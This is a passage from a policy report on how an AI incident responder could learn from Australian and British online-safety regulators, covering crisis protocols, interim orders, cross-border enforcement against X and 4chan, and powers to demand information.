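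eSafety also has narrower tools that can serve in a crisis. After violence in Sydney in April 2024, it told search engines to delete links to the footage and sent removal notices to websites, as eSafety's *Media statement* (2024) describes.

Blocking cuts off a whole site, so it suits a website devoted to violent footage much better than a large platform, where a few copies of a video sit among millions of harmless posts.

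Blocking would help with only some AI incidents. It could keep most Australians away from a foreign website that makes fake nudes, although people could get round the block with a virtual private network. It would not stop a criminal abroad from using an AI model against an Australian bank, because the attacker's connection to the model never passes through an Australian provider.

### Ofcom's crisis plans

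Ofcom is asking platforms to make their own preparations for crises. According to its *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*, it began this work on 23 October 2024, after the disorder that followed a knife attack in Southport, and published its decision more than 19 months later, on 9 June 2026. Parliament still had to consider the measures, even though Ofcom had moved them ahead of most of the others it consulted on at the same time.

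In Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), a crisis is an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK. It must also be highly likely to involve a surge in certain kinds of illegal content or content harmful to children, as a cause or a result. Large platforms at medium risk of such content, and platforms of any size at high risk, should:

- write a plan for recognising a crisis and responding to it
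- bring in a temporary team as soon as reasonably practicable once they decide that a crisis is happening or likely
- record their main decisions afterwards and assess how well the plan worked

Large platforms should also set up a direct line for the police. Ofcom can demand the record, which gives a platform some reason to keep it honestly. The measures are part of a code of practice, so a company may protect users in another way, but a company that follows the code counts as meeting the duties the code covers.

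The platform decides whether a crisis has begun. It must consider certain government notices about threats to the public, but nobody outside the platform can activate the plan. A platform that is slow to see the problem will be slow to start the response. Faster moderation also brings more mistakes, which Ofcom acknowledged when it judged the measures proportionate to the danger, according to a European Audiovisual Observatory summary.

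The list of illegal content in Ofcom's definition of a crisis covers terrorism, hate, harassment, stalking, threats and abuse, and foreign interference. A surge of AI-made nude images would probably not count. An AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers would count only if the event also involved a surge of the listed content.

An AI incident responder should adopt the same kind of preparation but change who can activate it. Each large developer could keep a written plan, a team that can meet at short notice and a direct line to the responder. Both the developer and the responder should be able to activate the plan, because the developer may see a fault first, while the responder may be first to learn that people are being hurt.

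### What Ofcom has asked Parliament to consider

Plans do not help when a company refuses to act. Ofcom can already ask a court for an interim business disruption measure before it finishes an investigation, but this is a poor emergency tool. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's group director for online safety explained that the regulator must show that the company is probably breaking its duties and that the harm is too serious to wait (Griffiths, 2026). In practice, showing a probable breach takes about as much evidence as getting a full order.

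Besides a proposal about unpaid fines, the letter suggested several changes:

- **Less evidence for interim orders.** Ofcom would need grounds to suspect a breach, together with urgency and a risk of serious harm to the public interest.
- **Orders against services that could come back.** At present Ofcom cannot start the process once a site has gone offline or blocked British users, even if its owner could reverse that easily.
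- **Orders that follow a site.** Ofcom could extend an order to mirror sites, which carry the same material at a new address, without returning to court.
- **An urgent power for Ofcom itself.** It could require a company to take interim action where there is a serious and immediate risk.

Griffiths suggested the last idea because a court-led process would remain slow even with the other changes. He said such a power would need "appropriate limits and safeguards" but did not propose any.

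### The case for an interim power, and the danger

The argument for an urgent power is strongest when a fault is ongoing. A nine-month investigation may be reasonable for deciding on a fine, but a fault that produces 1,000 images an hour would produce about 6.5 million in that time. Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January 2026 and was still giving updates on the Grok case in October (Ofcom, 2026). In many cases, wrongly suspending a feature is also easier to correct than wrongly leaving it on, because the company can switch the feature back on but can't undo what it did to people.

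Interim orders are risky because officials would issue them when they know least. A first report may be a hoax, or the fault may lie in an app built on the model, in which case the order would go to the wrong company. Officials may also feel safer giving an order than waiting, because the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to stop but will rarely notice the users who lost a harmless service. If that happened often, interim orders could become a way to punish companies without proving they did anything wrong.

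Tight deadlines have already met this objection. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that set very short deadlines for removing content. Truong and colleagues explain that platforms had no time to wait for a judge to decide whether content was unlawful. They add that fear of fines may lead platforms to remove lawful posts to be safe. A developer ordered to act within an hour could likewise shut down much more than the responder asked for.

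A regulator can judge whether to issue an order by multiplying the probability that the suspected fault is real by the harm the order would prevent each day if it is. The order does more good than harm if the result is greater than what people who use the product harmlessly would lose each day. If there is a 20% chance that a feature is creating 1,000 victims a day, the order would prevent 200 a day on average. That would easily justify suspending an image editor, but it might not justify withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on.

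Nobody can measure *h* and *c* in the same units, so comparing them still requires judgment. But the comparison supports asking for less evidence when the order is narrow and *c* is low.

Courts can already move quickly, since a judge can hear an urgent application at night. So requiring less evidence, as Griffiths suggests, might solve most of the problem without giving the regulator a new power, provided a delay of two or three days is tolerable. This would work less well against an AI agent that is already breaking into computers, because even preparing the papers could take too long. It is probably best to let the responder make a short first order and require a judge for anything longer.

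Three safeguards would limit the damage from a mistake.

The responder's own order should end after seven days unless a judge extends it. New Zealand's interim decisions last up to 20 working days and Australian blocks up to three months, but the limit for AI should be shorter because a popular AI product has many more harmless users than a violent video does. Since the harm from a wrong order grows with each day it lasts, a seven-day limit makes the worst case about a thirteenth as harmful as a three-month limit would. The responder should not be able to issue a second order on the same evidence.

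The EU's terrorism rule offers a useful model for reviewing orders quickly. When an authority in one country sends an order to a company based in another, the company or the person who posted the material can ask the authority in the company's home country to check it, and that authority has 72 hours to decide. A review of an AI order should be as quick, and the order should stay in force in the meantime. Celine Baumgarten waited eight months to learn whether a tribunal could hear her case, and a review that slow would be useless to someone challenging a seven-day order.

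The responder should publish a short notice on the first day, naming the product, the action and the kind of harm. Full reasons may have to wait until the developer has fixed the fault, because others could use them to exploit it. The responder should also publish how many of its interim orders it later withdrew or lost on review, because none would probably mean it is waiting too long, and half would mean it is acting on too little evidence.

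### How fast to act, by type of AI incident

The timescales below are judgments based on how each kind of harm builds up, since no public body has yet tested them on AI.

| Type of incident | How harm builds up | First action | Time to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude or similar item | Quickly at first, then slowly through copies | Remove it and block matching uploads | 24 to 48 hours from the victim's report |
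| Video of an attack | Mostly within hours, through copies | Share fingerprints among platforms | One hour |
| Feature that keeps producing harm | Steadily, or faster as use grows | Add a safeguard or switch it off | The same day |
| A few accounts misusing a model | For as long as they have access | Restrict the accounts, keep logs and warn targets | A few hours |
| Stolen weights or a dangerous open-weight release | Permanently, once someone has a copy | Stop the transfer or downloads, then warn those at risk | Minutes to stop copying; the same day for warnings |
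| AI agent outside its developer's control | Faster if it reaches more systems | Cancel its credentials and shut down its computers | Under an hour |

Some harms do not belong in an emergency system. If a chatbot gradually makes some of its users more isolated, taking a month to collect good evidence does relatively little harm, and a rushed order could cut off conversations that people rely on. The responder should use its ordinary powers in such cases, unless reports of self-harm or another immediate danger begin to arrive.

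In the fastest incidents, the developer or cloud provider will probably have to act before any official order arrives, so the law should require it to stop a clear danger at once and tell the responder while it does so. The responder can prepare by exchanging emergency contacts with these companies, much as EU authorities must introduce themselves before a first one-hour order, and by testing the phone numbers every few months. It also needs someone on duty at night and on weekends. A one-hour limit on the developer does not help if an engineer reports a runaway agent at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody reads the message until Monday.

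## Reaching companies in other countries

A company with no staff, property or bank account in a country can often ignore removal notices and fines from that country's regulator. A large company may remove the material for local users but leave it up for everyone else. eSafety and Ofcom have run into both problems since 2024. An AI incident responder outside the United States and China would face them from the start, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

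### The Wakeley video and the reach of an order

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. An 11-second clip of the attack spread online, and eSafety asked platforms to take it down. eSafety later said that Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok had acted quickly. On 16 April it sent removal notices to Meta, whose response satisfied the regulator, and to X, which had not acted on an informal request.

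The notice to X listed 65 posts. X geo-blocked them, so people with Australian internet addresses could not see them. eSafety objected that anyone in Australia with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, could still watch the video. It asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide. The court granted a temporary injunction on 22 April, when X's lawyer had only just received the papers, and kept it in force until 13 May. The judge then declined to extend it in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (Kennett, 2024).

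His reasoning favoured eSafety up to a point:

1. The removal notice was probably valid. People could argue about whether such a short clip was violent enough to count as class 1 material, but eSafety's official was entitled to think so.
2. Under the Act, a platform has removed material only when no user in Australia can reach it. Kennett took this to mean everyone physically in the country, including people using VPNs.
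3. However, a notice requires only "all reasonable steps". These are the steps that it is reasonable to make a company take, considering the cost, the difficulty and the interests of other people.
4. Hiding the posts worldwide was not such a step. It would have let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see on X. Under the comity of nations, the principle that states respect each other's authority, that decision belongs to each country's own government. Parliament would have had to say clearly that it wanted eSafety to have such a power.

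Kennett would have refused the extension even if he had accepted eSafety's reading of the Act. The injunction affected millions of people with no connection to Australia, and anyone determined to see the video could find it on other sites. Legal experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce it. But he said X could easily have justified choosing to delete the posts, as other platforms had.

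This ruling was on a temporary order. eSafety dropped the case in June 2024, before a final ruling, citing among other reasons the number of cases it was fighting. In October, eSafety and X settled X's separate tribunal challenge to the notice. eSafety said it preferred to wait for the government's review of online safety law.

Meanwhile the video stayed on X outside Australia. On 29 July 2024 a teenager in England searched X for it minutes before he left home. He then murdered three girls in Southport. The public inquiry into the murders found in its *Phase 1 report volume 1* that he had probably watched the video. It was legal in Britain. When British ministers asked platforms to remove it in January 2025, X refused, saying that the video did not break its rules and that the public had an interest in seeing it.

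A worldwide order might not have kept him from seeing the video, since copies existed elsewhere, and nobody has established that watching it influenced the attack. The geo-block protected most people in Australia but no one in other countries. Kennett's answer still seems right, because if Australia could hide a violent video from the whole world, it would be hard to explain why another government could not hide reports of its own abuses in the same way.

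### Why Ofcom has collected so little

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, for a total of more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Some of the unpaid fines are recent, and Ofcom may yet recover more.

In his letter to the House of Lords committee, Griffiths explained that recovery depends mainly on where a company keeps its assets. If the company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize them. If it does not, Ofcom has to work out who is behind the service and what they own, often with help from foreign police and private investigators. It must then find someone to serve with legal papers and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals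 very little.

Griffiths also pointed out that Ofcom's early targets were mostly small overseas services that posed particular risks. He expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and more likely to have British assets that Ofcom could pursue if they don't. This is plausible, but two payments totalling £135,000 are not enough to test it.

The largest platforms have so far fought Ofcom in British courts. Meta, TikTok and X challenged its demands for data on content moderation and lost in the High Court, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta has also gone to court over how Ofcom calculates its maximum fines. These cases are slow and expensive, but a company with a business in Britain has to obey the ruling.

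Sites sometimes change even when their fines go unpaid. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, mostly for having no age checks, and announced at the same time that the site had introduced them. That provider cannot have been one of the two that had paid by October, because its fine alone is more than five times the total paid by then. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account of a parliamentary hearing according to which three of the fined sites were carrying on unchanged and four were blocking British users, twice the number that had paid.

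Ofcom cannot currently seek business disruption measures just because a company has not paid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament make non-payment a sufficient reason. This would put pressure on sites that want to keep their British customers, but not on sites that have left the British market for good.

### 4chan and Kiwi Farms in an American court

The best-known refusal came from 4chan, an American message board with more than 20 million visitors a month, about 7% of them in Britain. In 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risks from illegal content and details of its worldwide revenue, but 4chan supplied neither. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, a maximum of £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for missing age checks.

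When Ofcom first fined 4chan, the forum's lawyer replied that the paperwork would make excellent bedding for his pet hamster. 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void* sets out the arguments on each side.

The forums said that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech, and conflicted with Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They also said the demands had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had sent them by email instead of through the US-UK legal assistance treaty.

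Before a court could consider any of this, the forums had to show that sovereign immunity did not apply. Under this rule, one country's courts do not normally hear suits against another country's public bodies. American law makes an exception for commercial activity, and the forums argued that the exception covered Ofcom because Ofcom charges platforms fees.

Ofcom answered that it was regulating, not trading. It compared itself to the American communications regulator, which nobody could sue in London over a regulatory dispute. It also argued that 4chan was subject to British law because the site had about 1.4 million British users a month and promoted this to potential advertisers. Ofcom added that 4chan could challenge any decision before a British tribunal.

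Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He held that Ofcom was immune because its conduct was regulatory. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the right to free speech or whether it could collect its fines.

The victory does not help Ofcom collect the fines. 4chan says it has no presence outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce them, and 4chan could then raise its free-speech arguments as a defence. Contreras wrote that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they need not enforce a foreign penalty even if it is compatible with the Constitution. His remarks are not binding, because the decision did not depend on them, but they are a discouraging sign for Ofcom.

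In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), regards the matter as over for all practical purposes. He quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for its legal costs in the American case, so nobody outside Ofcom can judge whether pursuing 4chan was worth the cost.

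Byrne goes too far when he says that Ofcom can't enforce the Act in America, at least if enforcement includes getting companies to comply. By his count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and only four refused, all of them his clients. Some of the others may have ignored the orders without saying so, but if most made changes, Ofcom has had a lot of influence over companies it could never have forced to pay. Byrne also accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan at home, which is close to Kennett's view that each country governs what its own residents can see.

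### The American objections

Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* noted that the suit began as the US government was increasingly resisting foreign rules that apply beyond their own borders. In February 2025 a presidential memorandum threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes on American technology companies. It also ordered a review of whether British and EU rules encourage those companies to restrict speech. In May the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials whom it holds responsible for censoring Americans. In August the FTC chairman warned companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to comply with foreign rules, including the Online Safety Act, could break American law.

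Washington's case is partly about money and partly about who makes the rules. A global platform may find it simpler to apply one set of rules everywhere, so a British rule can change what Americans may post to each other. Americans had no vote on that rule, and the US Constitution would protect much of the speech it affects.

Britain argues that the Act protects people in Britain, and that a foreign company doing business with them should follow the same law as a British one. A foreign carmaker has to meet British safety standards on cars it sells in Britain, and few people would call that an attack on the carmaker's home country. The United States has a removal law of its own, the Take It Down Act, so it does not oppose all such laws.

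The American objection is strong when a rule changes what people outside Britain can read, as eSafety's order in the Wakeley case would have done for people outside Australia. It is much weaker when a company can comply for British users alone. In practice the two situations are hard to separate, because the company decides whether to make a change locally or everywhere.

Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans targeted by their orders sue them in federal court. 4chan's suit failed because of immunity, so either law could allow a similar suit to go ahead. A small agency might then hesitate to send an order to any American company, including an AI developer.

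### What works across borders

Cooperation works best where both countries ban the same thing, so eSafety sends the INHOPE hotlines far more notifications about child sexual abuse material than it issues removal notices of any kind. The hotline in the country where the server is located contacts the hosting company or the local police. The host is breaking its own country's law, so nobody has to enforce an Australian order abroad.

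The method fails when the two countries disagree. A hotline could have done nothing about the Wakeley video in Britain, where it was legal.

Regulators from Australia, Fiji, Ireland and the United Kingdom also founded the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in 2022, and others have joined since. Members compare methods and try to make their rules more consistent. This saves companies from answering the same question in several formats and helps small regulators learn from large ones. But the network cannot give orders, and none of its founders has authority over a company in California.

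When a regulator can't reach a company directly, it can sometimes act on the businesses that company depends on. Payment firms, app stores and internet providers usually have local offices and more to lose than an obscure website. How well this works depends on how the service makes money. A subscription site would lose income if British cards stopped working, but a free forum might be barely affected. Byrne says that 4chan has already "priced in" a British block.

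Sometimes a service chooses to withdraw from a country. Kiwi Farms blocked British users, and Ofcom suspended its inquiry. If the problem is a lack of age checks, blocking nearly solves it, because British children can no longer open the site without a VPN. Blocking does much less for a British woman whose intimate images are on the site, because the images are harder to see in Britain but people elsewhere can still see them. It also takes the service away from British people who used it lawfully.

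### What a country without a leading developer can do

Most governments will have to deal with AI developers as eSafety deals with X, from another country and with a modest domestic market. They can still apply pressure in several ways.

| Source of pressure | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the market | The country can make sales conditional on obeying safety orders | The developer can leave, and free downloads continue |
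| Local offices and bank accounts | A court can seize assets to pay a fine | Customers may pay the foreign parent company directly |
| Data centres in the country | A court can order the operator to keep logs or shut down computers | The developer can move the work abroad |
| App stores and payment firms | They can stop offering an app or taking subscriptions | The website may still work, and many products are free |
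| Large customers, including government | They can suspend their own use and insist on safety terms in contracts | It protects only those customers and the people they serve |

Data centres deserve more attention than they get. A country with no leading developer may still contain thousands of computers that run foreign models. If a stolen model or a runaway agent is using a server in Sydney, an Australian court has authority over whoever operates that server, wherever the developer is.

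Market access is the broadest source of pressure, and its strength depends on the size of the market. Suppose that a developer earns 2% of its revenue in one country. If that country orders it to switch off an image feature for local users, at a cost of 0.1% of its revenue, the developer will probably obey. If the order covered the whole world and cost 5%, leaving the country would be cheaper. But if five such countries gave the same order together, leaving all of them would cost 10%, and obeying would again be cheaper. A real company would also consider its reputation and the precedent, but this invented example suggests that a small country should ask for local changes when it acts alone and look for partners before it demands global ones.

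A developer may fix a model worldwide even if the responder demands the fix only for local users. Once it has fixed a dangerous fault, it has little reason to keep the faulty version running elsewhere, and maintaining two versions costs money. X, by contrast, could hide 65 posts in one country at almost no cost, so it had no practical reason to hide them elsewhere. The responder should therefore specify the fault that the developer must fix for local users and let the developer decide where else to apply the fix. This also avoids the legal problem in the Wakeley case.

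The free-speech objection should be weaker for many AI incidents too. An order to stop an agent from breaking into computers does not restrict anyone's opinions. An American developer could make a stronger free-speech argument against an order not to publish a model's weights, because American courts have sometimes protected software code as speech. Contreras's other point, that American courts need not enforce foreign penalties, could apply to a fine for any kind of AI incident.

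A responder can avoid the argument over emailed notices by requiring each developer that sells in the country to name a local representative who can receive legal documents. The EU AI Act already requires this of most foreign providers of general-purpose models. A developer with a representative could still disobey an order, but it could no longer claim that it had never properly received one.

### What geo-blocking can contain

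In January 2026 some governments blocked Grok within their borders over its sexualised images. The effectiveness of such a block depends on where the user and the victim are.

| Situation | Does a geo-block help? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a local user to harm himself | Mostly, unless he uses a VPN |
| A local user makes a fake nude of a local woman | Partly, because he may use a VPN or another tool |
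| A user abroad makes a fake nude of a local woman | No, because his access is unaffected |
| Someone runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model | No, because the copy does not need the developer's service |

A geo-block therefore suits products that harm the people who use them. If the victim is someone else, the country needs the developer to fix the model or close the user's account.

Neither remedy affects private copies of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that licence terms are often hard to enforce. For example, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

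In one respect, though, open weights make a regulator's job easier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights. If an Australian company runs one of these models on its own servers and sells a chatbot built on it, eSafety or an AI responder does not need to reach anyone in China. The company operating the model is in Australia, has Australian assets and can change the model's settings or shut it down. This helps only with operators who do business openly.

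### How governments share news of AI incidents

A government that cannot compel a developer at least needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. Several existing arrangements would help with part of this:

- National cybersecurity teams regularly exchange warnings about attacks and software flaws.
- Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, each keep a contact point open day and night that can help to preserve electronic evidence. The United States belongs to it, but China does not.
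- Under the EU AI Act, national authorities must tell the European Commission about serious incidents.
- The OECD has published a common format for describing AI incidents, which countries may use if they wish.
- A network of government AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, works mainly on how to test models.

None of these obliges the United States or China to warn another country that a model in use there is dangerous. The cybersecurity channels would probably carry news of an attack by an AI agent, because it would look like any other intrusion. They are much less likely to carry news that a chatbot update is harming vulnerable users. A developer might report such a fault to the EU's AI Office, but a regulator in New Zealand might learn of it only from a newspaper.

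The quickest remedy would be to get incident reports from developers rather than from governments. A country could require any developer that sells there to send the country's incident responder a copy of each incident report the developer files in California, New York or Brussels, on the same day. This would take little extra work because the developer has already written the report, and it would not restrict what people in other countries may say or see. Developers would reasonably want a promise of confidentiality, since a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. The responder would also depend on those other laws' definitions of an incident, so it would not receive reports of incidents that they leave out.

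Governments could then build a system like INHOPE's, in which the responder that receives a report passes it to its counterpart in the country where the developer or the computer running the model is located. They should begin with events that nearly every government wants to stop, such as theft of model weights, help with biological weapons and AI agents breaking into computer systems. China and the United States disagree about much online speech, but neither wants an unknown group running a stolen model on its servers.

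## Finding out what happened and checking that it is fixed

A developer that reports an incident within days often won't know the cause yet, and it may leave out embarrassing details. So a responder needs the power to demand records and a way to check the answers. eSafety and Ofcom have both demanded information from large platforms. In the best-documented case, eSafety got the missing answers within weeks but took three years to get a penalty.

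### Powers to demand information

eSafety's main tool is the transparency notice. The Australian government sets Basic Online Safety Expectations, such as taking reasonable steps to keep users safe and running a complaints system. eSafety can order a company to report on how far it meets them, either once or at regular intervals. The company must answer as far as it is capable of doing so, and a court can fine it if it does not. The 2021 Act sets no fine for falling short of the Expectations themselves, so a company takes less legal risk by admitting poor practice than by leaving an answer blank.

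In March 2024, eSafety sent X such a notice about terrorist and violent extremist material, and X disputed what the notice could contain. According to eSafety's list of its legal proceedings, a tribunal ruled that the regulator could ask specific questions if it framed them by reference to the Expectations.

Ofcom's power is broader, because it can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including to decide whether to act. The notices it sent Meta, TikTok and X in February 2026 covered six kinds of information, including user numbers and British users' appeals against moderation decisions. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta objected to detailed questions about seven of its services. Ofcom replied that it had already narrowed the request.

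TikTok's more serious objection was that Ofcom was using a general power to get round the limits on a specific one, which a public body may not do. The Online Safety Act has separate rules for published transparency reports, which cover less information and could not have taken effect before June 2026. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the High Court nevertheless ruled for Ofcom because transparency reports inform the public, whereas the notices inform Ofcom, which might not be allowed to publish the answers. The ruling came on 30 October, eight months after the notices.

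Fines for ignoring information requests have been small so far. Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, but only £30,000 of that was for ignoring a request. A fine that small would not deter a developer with something serious to hide.

An AI incident responder should have a power to demand information as broad as Ofcom's, because it cannot know in advance which records will matter. But each demand should be narrow. X told the court that answering Ofcom would cost it millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times. A company answering a long questionnaire also has fewer people free to fix the fault. During an incident, five questions with a deadline of a few hours would be more useful than fifty with a deadline of a month.

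### What the published answers revealed

eSafety requires Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years on child sexual abuse and sexual extortion. It publishes summaries of the answers. The third of four reports, in July 2026, concentrated on sexual extortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to share a victim's intimate images.

eSafety found that companies were making too little use of software that recognises the scripts blackmailers use. WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord and Google Messages had gaps in their reporting tools, and some services had no dedicated category for these harms. Only Microsoft was using tools to detect live child abuse in video calls. Several companies still did not look for previously unseen abuse images on all parts of their services, a weakness that both earlier reports had noted.

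Some companies had improved since those reports. Google and Snap did more to detect known abuse material, Meta introduced new tools to detect grooming, and Discord began blocking links to known material. eSafety says these changes followed its engagement with the companies, but the companies might have made some of them anyway. Asking repeatedly does at least show when nothing has changed. A single notice would have shown the gap in detecting new images, but not that it had persisted through three reports.

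The complaints eSafety receives also help it judge platforms' answers. Its investigators keep seeing the same scripts and images in different extortion cases, which is evidence that platforms could detect more of these cases. An AI responder could check developers' answers against reports from the public in the same way.

### Three years for a penalty

The notice that eSafety sent Twitter in 2023, about child sexual abuse material, shows how long compulsion can take.

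| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2023 | eSafety sends Twitter 31 questions, due on 29 March |
| 15 March 2023 | Twitter, Inc. merges into X Corp |
| 29 March 2023 | X replies, leaving some questions blank and answering others only in part |
| 6 April 2023 | eSafety lists the gaps |
| 5 May 2023 | X supplies the missing answers |
| September 2023 | eSafety issues a fine of A$610,500, which X does not pay |
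| December 2023 | eSafety goes to court |
| October 2024 | The Federal Court rules that X must comply with a notice addressed to Twitter |
| July 2025 | X loses its appeal |
| 21 May 2026 | The court orders X to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs |

eSafety had its answers 72 days after the notice, and the remaining three years were about the punishment. Much of that time went on X's argument that it did not have to answer for a company that no longer existed. AI companies also merge and restructure, so the law should state that the duty to answer passes to whoever takes over the business.

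In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), Justice Wheelahan approved a penalty that the two sides had agreed on. He said a penalty near the maximum of A$687,500 was appropriate so that it would not be "simply a cost of doing business". It is hard to believe that such a penalty would be more than that for a company of X's size. By refusing to pay in 2023, X added only A$39,500 to its penalty, besides legal costs, and delayed payment for more than two years. A fine that grew each day until the company answered would give it a stronger reason to answer quickly.

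The judge also kept X's answers confidential, because they described how X detects abuse material and offenders could use them to avoid detection. Answers about AI safeguards will raise the same problem. A responder will need full answers for its investigators and summaries for everyone else, like those in eSafety's periodic reports.

### The industry-standard case

X did win a different case in August 2026, over an Australian safety standard for "relevant electronic services", a category that typically includes messaging, email and gaming. The standard has rules on material such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety applied it to X because X's users can message each other.

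Justice Elizabeth Raper held that the Online Safety Act puts each service in a single category, and both sides agreed that X was a social media service. The standard therefore does not apply to X. She was concerned that eSafety's reading would let it impose a standard on a company already covered by a code that industry had helped to write. X had wanted her to find the standard invalid, but she did not, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Services in the category the standard covers must still follow it, and X must still follow the social media code.

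The ruling could cause problems for AI investigations because one product may be a chatbot, a search engine and an agent that sends emails. If the law allows only one category per product, a company could spend a year arguing about which category applies while investigators wait for its logs. An AI responder's power to demand information should cover anyone who holds relevant evidence, whatever kind of service they run.

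### X's commitments to Ofcom

Ofcom took a quicker route with hate and terrorist content on X. In December 2025 it began checking how the largest platforms handle reports of such material, and collected evidence from eight outside organisations. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted these commitments from X:

- It will review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
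- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will block British access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
- It will talk to expert groups whose earlier reports seemed to go unanswered.
- It will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

The targets cover only reports made through X's dedicated British form. Ofcom's statement sets no penalty for missing them, although X's duties under the Online Safety Act still apply.

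On 14 October, Ofcom gave an update on X's first quarterly report. X had met the targets for reviewing reports, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X takes down illegal content, as Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* also notes. Five months of negotiation had produced a measurable change in review speed, much sooner than a court case would have, but review speed was what X had promised to measure.

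The commitments set targets for how quickly moderators review reports, not how quickly they remove posts. A moderator who looks at a terrorist video after an hour and wrongly leaves it up has met the target. The two are easy to confuse, and Good Law Project, a campaign group whose complaint preceded Ofcom's work, described the commitments as targets for removal times.

Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 reports, 400 of them about illegal posts. The first reviews everything within ten hours but removes only 200 of the illegal posts. The second takes 30 hours on average and removes 380. Only the first meets X's 24-hour target, but it leaves 200 illegal posts online, compared with 20 on the second.

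Averages can also hide long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in two hours, it could take an average of six days on the other 15% and still meet both targets.

A better measure would start with a random sample of reported posts. Independent reviewers would decide which were illegal, then check how many of those the platform had removed and how quickly. They should also count the lawful posts it removed, since a platform could otherwise get a perfect score by deleting every reported post. Ofcom says it will do a large-scale analysis of how quickly and effectively platforms act once they know of illegal content, which could fill much of this gap.

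Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind these commitments. When asked for it, Ofcom released some and withheld the rest, partly because British law bars it from disclosing information about a business without consent. An AI responder that negotiates commitments should require the developer to agree at the start which figures will become public.

### The evidence an AI investigator needs

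An investigator may be able to judge a post from a screenshot, but needs records from several organisations to explain why a model gave dangerous advice or an agent broke into a computer. The judgments in the last column below are rough because companies keep records for different periods.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How soon it may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What the user asked and how the model replied | The developer or the company that runs the product | Within weeks if deletion is automatic; at once if nobody stores them |
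| Records of an agent's actions and permissions | What the agent did and who allowed it | The agent's operator and the services it used | Within hours if it ran on a temporary computer |
| The exact model version, instructions and filters | Whether the fault can be reproduced | The developer and the company that runs the product | At the next update, unless someone keeps a copy |
| Test results | Whether the developer knew of the fault | The developer and outside evaluators | Usually months or years, but raw results may go sooner |
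| Account and payment records | Who used the system | The developer, payment firms and cloud providers | Weeks or months after an account closes |
| Approvals, risk assessments and staff messages | Why the company released the system | The developer | Within days if messages delete themselves |

Sidhu and colleagues stress that both technical and organisational records, such as changes to safeguards after release, need to be kept. Without organisational records, an investigator might learn that a filter failed but not that a manager had approved weakening it. They add that the memory systems of AI agents may not record enough to trace an incident, particularly when several agents work together. In those cases, a power to demand logs would not help, because the necessary records would not exist.

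Logs also contain private conversations, and removing names does not always protect the people in them. A responder should therefore ask for the logs from the accounts and dates connected to an incident before it asks for the full set.

### Investigating with and without blame

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from punishing anyone for it. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. Police and regulators can hold separate inquiries. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it within ten days.

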